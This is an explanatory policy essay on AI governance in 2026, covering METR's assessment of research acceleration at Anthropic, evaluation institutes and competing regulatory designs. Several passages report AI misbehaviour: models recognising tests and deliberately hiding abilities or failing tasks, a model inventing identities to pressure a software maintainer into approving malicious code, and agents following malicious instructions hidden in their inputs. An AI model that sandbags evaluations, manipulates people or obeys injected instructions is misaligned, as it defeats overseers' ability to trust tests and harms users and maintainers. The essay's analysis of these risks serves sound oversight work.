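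Access made a difference in two ways. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

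METR had already tried to answer related questions with less information. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's public statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. With deeper access, METR could give its own estimate instead of only criticising the company's.

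In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

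#### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on missing evidence.

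That concern is reasonable, because publishing a better training method could speed up the race that METR was studying. But redacting the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. A government auditor with security clearance could check the redacted evidence without publishing it.

METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

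Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a more permanent arrangement. The company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computation. Using several organisations would make it harder for Anthropic to quietly replace an evaluator that criticised it, but all of them would still need Anthropic's invitation to be there.

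### Models that recognise a test

Both specific and general tests assume that a model behaves the same way when tested as it does in use. That assumption is less safe now that models often recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability by asking models to rate how likely each of 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for random guessing.

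A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than usual or deliberately do badly. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance a model has a dangerous ability, and their test detects the ability 90 per cent of the time when it is present. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test 40 per cent of the time and then always hides its ability, the chance after a clean result is about 10 per cent, roughly four times what the testers would estimate if they ignored this problem.

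A model could also distort time horizons and benchmark indexes by failing long tasks on purpose. Perplexity is probably less vulnerable to this, because developers measure it on the raw model, before they train it to pursue tasks. A developer could still distort the figure, as the example with the letter Z shows.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure cannot solve this problem. A court can order a company to publish a secret but simple statistical program, and experts can then check it. But even full access to an advanced model's weights and training records may not show testers how the model will behave when it detects no monitoring.

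Access gives investigators evidence beyond the model's answers to test questions, although Rost is right that it is no guarantee. They can read logs of the model's ordinary work, compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour inside the company, and interview the people who trained it. METR used records and interviews at Anthropic, although its benchmark evidence would still be misleading if the models had concealed their abilities. Testers can also make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real tasks. This takes continual work, because details that fool one model may reveal to the next that it is being tested.

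### What the UK and US institutes kept

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of problems, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them and which tools it can use, and a "scorer" that marks the results. The same software can run a virology exam or a simulated cyberattack on models from different companies.

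Inspect is therefore a common layer, in the sense used for the Internet, between many tests and many models. It has outlasted some of the tests people ran on it. METR moved its time horizon work to Inspect for the January 2026 revision and stopped maintaining its own system for that purpose. But testers must still decide which problems to write, and they cannot use Inspect to test a model that the developer refuses to share.

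In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse. The institute kept its research staff, software and arrangements with developers, and in 2026 it was still testing advanced models. According to a summary by Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during one of the institute's tests to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

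The American institute changed direction more sharply. It began work in early 2024 within NIST, the standards agency, and that August signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In November, it and the British institute published the results of their joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards.

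President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new instructions included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American companies. It was to remain the industry's main government contact for voluntary tests, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

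The agreements survived the institute's change of name. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a way of manipulating the AI could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Later that month the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. Some of the institute's technical work also carried over, as it had published research on such attacks in January, before it was renamed.

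These histories and METR's suggest that staff, software and access last longer than a list of dangers or a particular set of questions. METR began as part of another non-profit and tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources. It later developed the time-horizon measure, tested how well OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal agents, and investigated the Hugging Face breach. Knowing only how to run the 2023 GPT-4 test would have been of little help with this later work.

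Tests are still necessary because staff with access to a model need something to measure, and repeating an old test shows whether the model has changed. A government can fund each test for a few years and expect to replace it, but skilled testers may leave if their jobs depend on the same short grants. Access also needs protection. Both institutes began with voluntary agreements, so a developer could remain a partner and still refuse a particular request, as Anthropic did with METR's check on computation.

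## Broad government capacity or a regime for named threats

Skilled staff and access to AI models have outlasted particular lists of dangers, which is a reason to fund them before anyone knows which dangers will come. *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, bases a government strategy on this reasoning. A rival approach would give an agency strong powers over a few extreme threats and leave other harms to other laws.

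### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years developers will build "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody can say with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
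3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives.

They do not defend the first assumption, so the essay is for people who already find it plausible. They conclude that governments should hold back from restrictive regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. The table lists their main measures.

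| Measure | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers publish what is safe to publish and send sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors later check their compliance. |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can tell an agency about serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. |
| Evaluations | Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a legal basis, a wider mandate and more money. |
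| Security | The government writes voluntary standards for protecting model weights and could make them a condition of federal contracts. |
| Hiring | Agencies recruit more experts than they need today, and may keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. |
| Definitions | Agencies decide which models or companies the rules cover, and update the answer. |
| State laws | Congress overrides state AI laws only after it has chosen a federal approach. |

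Some of these measures would place very little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

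Whistleblower protection also costs little, and it can cover dangers that legislators have not thought of. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. Other employees must rely on general laws, which mostly protect people who report a legal violation. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released such a model without warning and without breaking any law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

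This programme is general-purpose but far from minimal. It requires little of companies but a lot of government, which would need testers, secure computers, auditors and a reserve of experts. It also depends mainly on what developers and their employees know, and offers little to a hospital or parent who wants to report harm.

#### Spending almost without limit

Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because governments would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that a measure is worth taking even if it has only a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition. A measure with those odds is worthwhile if success would bring benefits worth more than 20 times its cost. If the transition is comparable to the industrial revolution, a great many programmes will meet that condition.

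The test is so easy to pass that it doesn't help a government choose among programmes. It would have justified BioWatch indefinitely, since even a small chance of saving thousands of lives is worth a lot. Programmes also compete for specialists and for senators' influence, as well as for money. Still, the United States may be some way from these limits. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American centre, and Winter and Bullock think that even Britain spends far too little.

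### Two tests of updatable definitions

Many AI laws apply only above some threshold, so that small companies are exempt. Winter and Bullock want an agency to set the threshold and revise it. Their main example is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 but the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an advanced reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and that changing it would have required a new bill.

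The example is good evidence that training cost is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence that the law would have failed. The $6 million excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. The leading American developers were spending much more than $100 million on their largest models, so the bill would still have covered most of the models its sponsors worried about. Whether it mattered that R1 fell outside the bill depends on how dangerous R1 was.

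A less familiar detail of the bill better supports Winter and Bullock's argument. To be covered by SB 1047, a model also had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that a state agency could have changed starting in 2027. DeepSeek's base model used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The agency could have lowered it enough to include the model, but the bill's fixed cost threshold would still have excluded the model.

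Earlier versions of the bill had no fixed price. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added it to reassure start-ups that only very large businesses would have to comply. A price that an agency could revise would reassure start-ups less.

The agency would also need to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy researcher Dean Ball expects any ability that is expensive now to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If training costs fell at that rate, a threshold meant to catch one dangerous ability would have to drop from $100 million to $1 million in two years, and would soon cover small firms and universities. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models would have to rise as the leading developers spent more. Legislators can let officials set the amount, but they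 have to say whether it should track a dangerous ability or the most advanced models.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act began with the wrong categories, which are harder to fix than a wrong number. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that the 2021 draft followed product safety law and focused on particular uses of AI. That approach suited a program built for one job, such as judging loan applications, but not a model that one company sells for thousands of purposes. Legislators were still working on the text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the process. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to add them.

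Fortunately for the EU, ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still a draft. If it had appeared after the Act entered into force in August 2024, the EU would have had to amend the law. An agency that could only adjust thresholds could not have solved the problem, because the draft had no suitable threshold to adjust.

The finished Act is more flexible. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the European Commission can change that figure or add other models. But officials cannot change the Act's focus on models rather than the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock report that companies often cannot tell whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own legal duties. In July 2025 the Commission offered the rule of thumb that a company generally takes on those duties if its modification uses more than a third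 of the original training computation. This guidance helps with large modifications but is less useful for a developer that updates its own model almost every week.

Ball would avoid the question by regulating the company. A firm's legal identity lasts much longer than any of its models, and rules for the whole firm could also cover models it uses only internally, such as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach.

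### Ortega's regime for extreme threats

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes nearly the opposite approach in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The paper puts frontier AI in the same group as nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, because in each field the worst disaster could kill thousands of people within months. The proposed regime deals only with threats on that scale. It works as follows:

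1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", an argument backed by evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure.
2. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident.
3. The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
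4. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency response, such as warning electricity companies.
5. The agency can investigate the cause, using the developer's records and access to the model.
6. It can order all relevant developers to change their safety and security procedures.

Ortega gives practical reasons for keeping the regime narrow. Most AI companies would have little to do, and officials would not waste time on minor reports. Staff could also decide quickly whether to report. The OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard includes events that "could plausibly lead" to several kinds of harm, and an engineer on night duty may not know whether an attack on a water plant qualifies. Comparing the event with a written claim should be easier. This comparison also catches warnings before anyone is hurt, as nuclear regulation does. In 2024 an American nuclear power station had to report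 that a secondary containment building had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign of an accident.

The paper's invented example shows how a tailored regime could add new threats to its list. An attacker gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to write deceptive emails to workers at an electricity grid. The developer had never considered such emails, but it had claimed in its case that nobody could get around the safeguards. The attack weakens that claim, so the developer reports it. The agency then requires every developer to consider deceptive emails. The list can grow this way without a new law, provided each new threat contradicts something a developer has already claimed.

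This gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests letting the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model "does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But a broad claim brings back the uncertainty the regime was supposed to remove, because "unacceptable" is no easier to judge than "plausibly". The paper also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, how hard developers must look for incidents, and whether the agency would have the skills to investigate them.

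The regime covers only models that the public can use, so it might have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use too.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Radical optionality | Ortega's regime |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for taxpayers, low for companies | Probably lower for taxpayers, higher for frontier developers |
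| Clarity | Companies know what to report now, but not what later rules will demand | Developers compare events with their own written claims |
| Coverage | Many kinds of serious danger, mostly as developers and their staff see them | Extreme threats to national security from released models |
| Political support | Wide agreement on testing and hiring, less on paying for them | Fits the present concern with national security, though companies may resist binding orders |

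The difference in coverage matters most for harms that are serious but not catastrophic. If a chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, officials with broad capacity could study the problem, but Ortega's agency would have no authority over it. Neither design gives hospitals their own way to report, though Ortega acknowledges that customers and other developers may need one.

Winter and Bullock say their measures are more politically realistic, noting that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Anthropic all favour more testing. Yet a Senate bill to create a federal testing programme had made no serious progress when they wrote. Fear of a specific danger has since changed more minds. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, most visibly among Trump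 administration officials.

A government might therefore find it easier to fund broad capacity by starting with a named threat, as the United States did when fear of germ warfare helped create the Epidemic Intelligence Service. The two designs also complement each other. Ortega's agency could not investigate anything without the kind of staff that Winter and Bullock want to hire, and a government with such staff could make Ortega's regime its first binding rule.

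### Registration and private overseers

Hadfield thinks the debate focuses too much on what the rules should be and too little on the legal machinery for making and applying them. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. The proposed threshold was just above the size of GPT-4 because governments' knowledge ended there, although nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that size.

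The register resembles a common layer, because it would make each model known to the state and let other agencies add their own rules. But Hadfield would also penalise businesses that buy an unregistered model, much as the law penalises employers who hire people without permission to work. Customers would then do much of the enforcement, and the government could stop sales of a model quickly by suspending its registration. This "off-switch" would work against dangers of any kind. It would also give great power to whoever controls the register, so the law would need to specify who could suspend a registration and on what grounds.

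Hadfield would also register AI agents. If an agent breaks a contract, the other party needs to know whom to sue, just as people who deal with a company can look up its legal address. Registration would help less against an agent that conceals its identity or escapes from a test.

Her other proposal, developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, is a regulatory market. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license private regulators to work out the tests and procedures, and each developer would choose its own regulator from among them. The licensing system is general-purpose, but every outcome concerns a danger that somebody has named. Some outcomes are also much easier to check than others. Officials can count crashes involving driverless cars, but they would find it much harder to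 spot a poor test of whether a model helps people develop biological weapons.

Ball proposes a voluntary system of private governance. The government would authorise and supervise private bodies, which would certify developers that meet a high standard of care. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball compares this to a constitution, which sets up ways of solving problems without listing the problems. He doubts that a regime for all AI is possible yet, so he would start with frontier companies.

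Liability law is itself general-purpose, because victims can sue over a kind of harm that no legislator foresaw. If certification protects developers from liability, victims of a new form of misuse that the certifier overlooked might lose that recourse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, relies on liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, to give a developer's other duties consequences. It also suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

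Letting developers choose their certifier also risks rewarding the most lenient one. Ball's safeguards against this depend on a government office that can recognise bad work. Winter and Bullock make the same point about Hadfield and Clark's plan. Bullock (2026) still considers both plans compatible with radical optionality, because private regulators would give governments more tools to choose from.

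### Misuse, democratic control and disuse

#### Powers that governments misuse

Officials with more capacity to regulate may use it too soon or for bad reasons. Winter and Bullock compare this to handing regulators a hammer and watching them imagine nails. They reply that their measures mostly produce knowledge, and that skill at testing models is hard to abuse. Because of the risk of misuse, they chose not to recommend wider emergency powers.

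In 2026 the US government showed that it could intervene forcefully with existing powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that month had asked for voluntary access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as licensing in practice.

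The government had no law written for dangerous AI models, so it stretched export controls, which exist to regulate what leaves the country. This supports Winter and Bullock's warning that an unprepared government will act clumsily. It also supports their critics, because officials who stretch an old power may also stretch a new one.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises the same difficulty. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's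 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

Winter and Bullock, writing before these rulings, thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also admitted that in a real emergency the government might need to do these same things, such as cutting a company out of the defence supply chain or forcing it to change a model.

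Winter and Bullock's main safeguard is oversight by elected branches of government, including the White House. That would have helped little here, because the executive branch itself took both actions. A reader commenting on Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence in June, so a new AI agency might not be independent of the president either. Winter and Bullock also suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This could limit how officials use AI, but it would not restrict how they treat AI companies.

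A narrow regime would not necessarily be safer from misuse. Ortega's proposal covers only national security, which was also the government's justification for treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The danger depends more on what an agency may order companies to do than on how many threats it may study, and Ortega's agency could order them to do a lot.

#### Rules that voters cannot easily control

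An agency can update a definition faster than a legislature, but voters cannot remove its staff. If it skips public consultation to save time, companies and citizens also lose their chance to object. The US Supreme Court has recently limited how much rulemaking power Congress can give to agencies, so courts might strike down a very broad grant. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility reduces democratic control, and would limit what legislatures delegate. They add that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something much less democratic, such as a rushed state takeover of AI development.

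The EU AI Act compromises by letting the Commission change the computing threshold for general-purpose models, but allowing the European Parliament or the member governments to block the change. Hadfield points to a democratic deficit in the present system too, because AI companies and industry-led standards bodies largely decide how much risk is acceptable. In a regulatory market, governments would make that decision and leave the technical details to private regulators.

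#### Capacity that nobody uses

Winter and Bullock concede that most of the capacity would be redundant if AI progress levelled off. They consider this acceptable because it would be worse for a government to need the capacity and fail to use it. Their essay describes in detail how to prepare, but gives little guidance on what evidence should end the period of restraint.

One of their suggestions that could help is for legislators to pass "if-then" rules in advance, similar to the commitments in developers' safety frameworks. However, somebody has to name the condition, so these rules suit known dangers. An official will have to decide how to handle dangers that nobody has described. The law could at least make that decision harder to avoid, for example by requiring the agency's head to respond publicly within 30 days when its own testers recommend action.

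### The federal bills of late 2026

Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state AI laws early because such a decision would be hard to reverse. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If it blocked state AI laws without replacing them, the country might have neither state nor federal AI rules for years. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill.

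The idea returned in 2026 in a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought this clause made it harmful overall. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

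By early December the position had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. None has become law. The table shows how they differ.

| Bill | Stage in early December | Distinctive features |
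|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

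The power to block a model is general, since a model may be dangerous in a way Congress never discussed. The bills' sponsors describe limits based mainly on who builds a model and how severe the danger is. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, set duties according to the developer's size and required assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could do well on such an assessment and still sell a chatbot that harms individual people.

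The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards general powers. Its emergency authority would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its liability rule would also suit a case like the Hugging Face breach, because the victim would not have to prove deception or a greater risk of catastrophe.

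That broad capacity would take time to put in place. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. When METR first measured the length of tasks that models can complete, it was doubling every seven months. At that rate, models in July 2028 could complete tasks about six times as long as when the Act passed.

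The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would depend just as much on recruitment, whatever dates Congress wrote into them. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release is effective only to the extent that the government's testers can keep up. If approval became compulsory before the new regulator had enough staff, the regulator would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. The FRONTIER Act could start earlier, with the safety documents that developers already publish, but it would also need auditors. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, whose endorsement appears in Capitol Releases, hopes that a competitive market of independent verifiers will supply them.

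The White House has moved faster. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The requirement has no statute behind it, so a later administration could drop it just as quickly.
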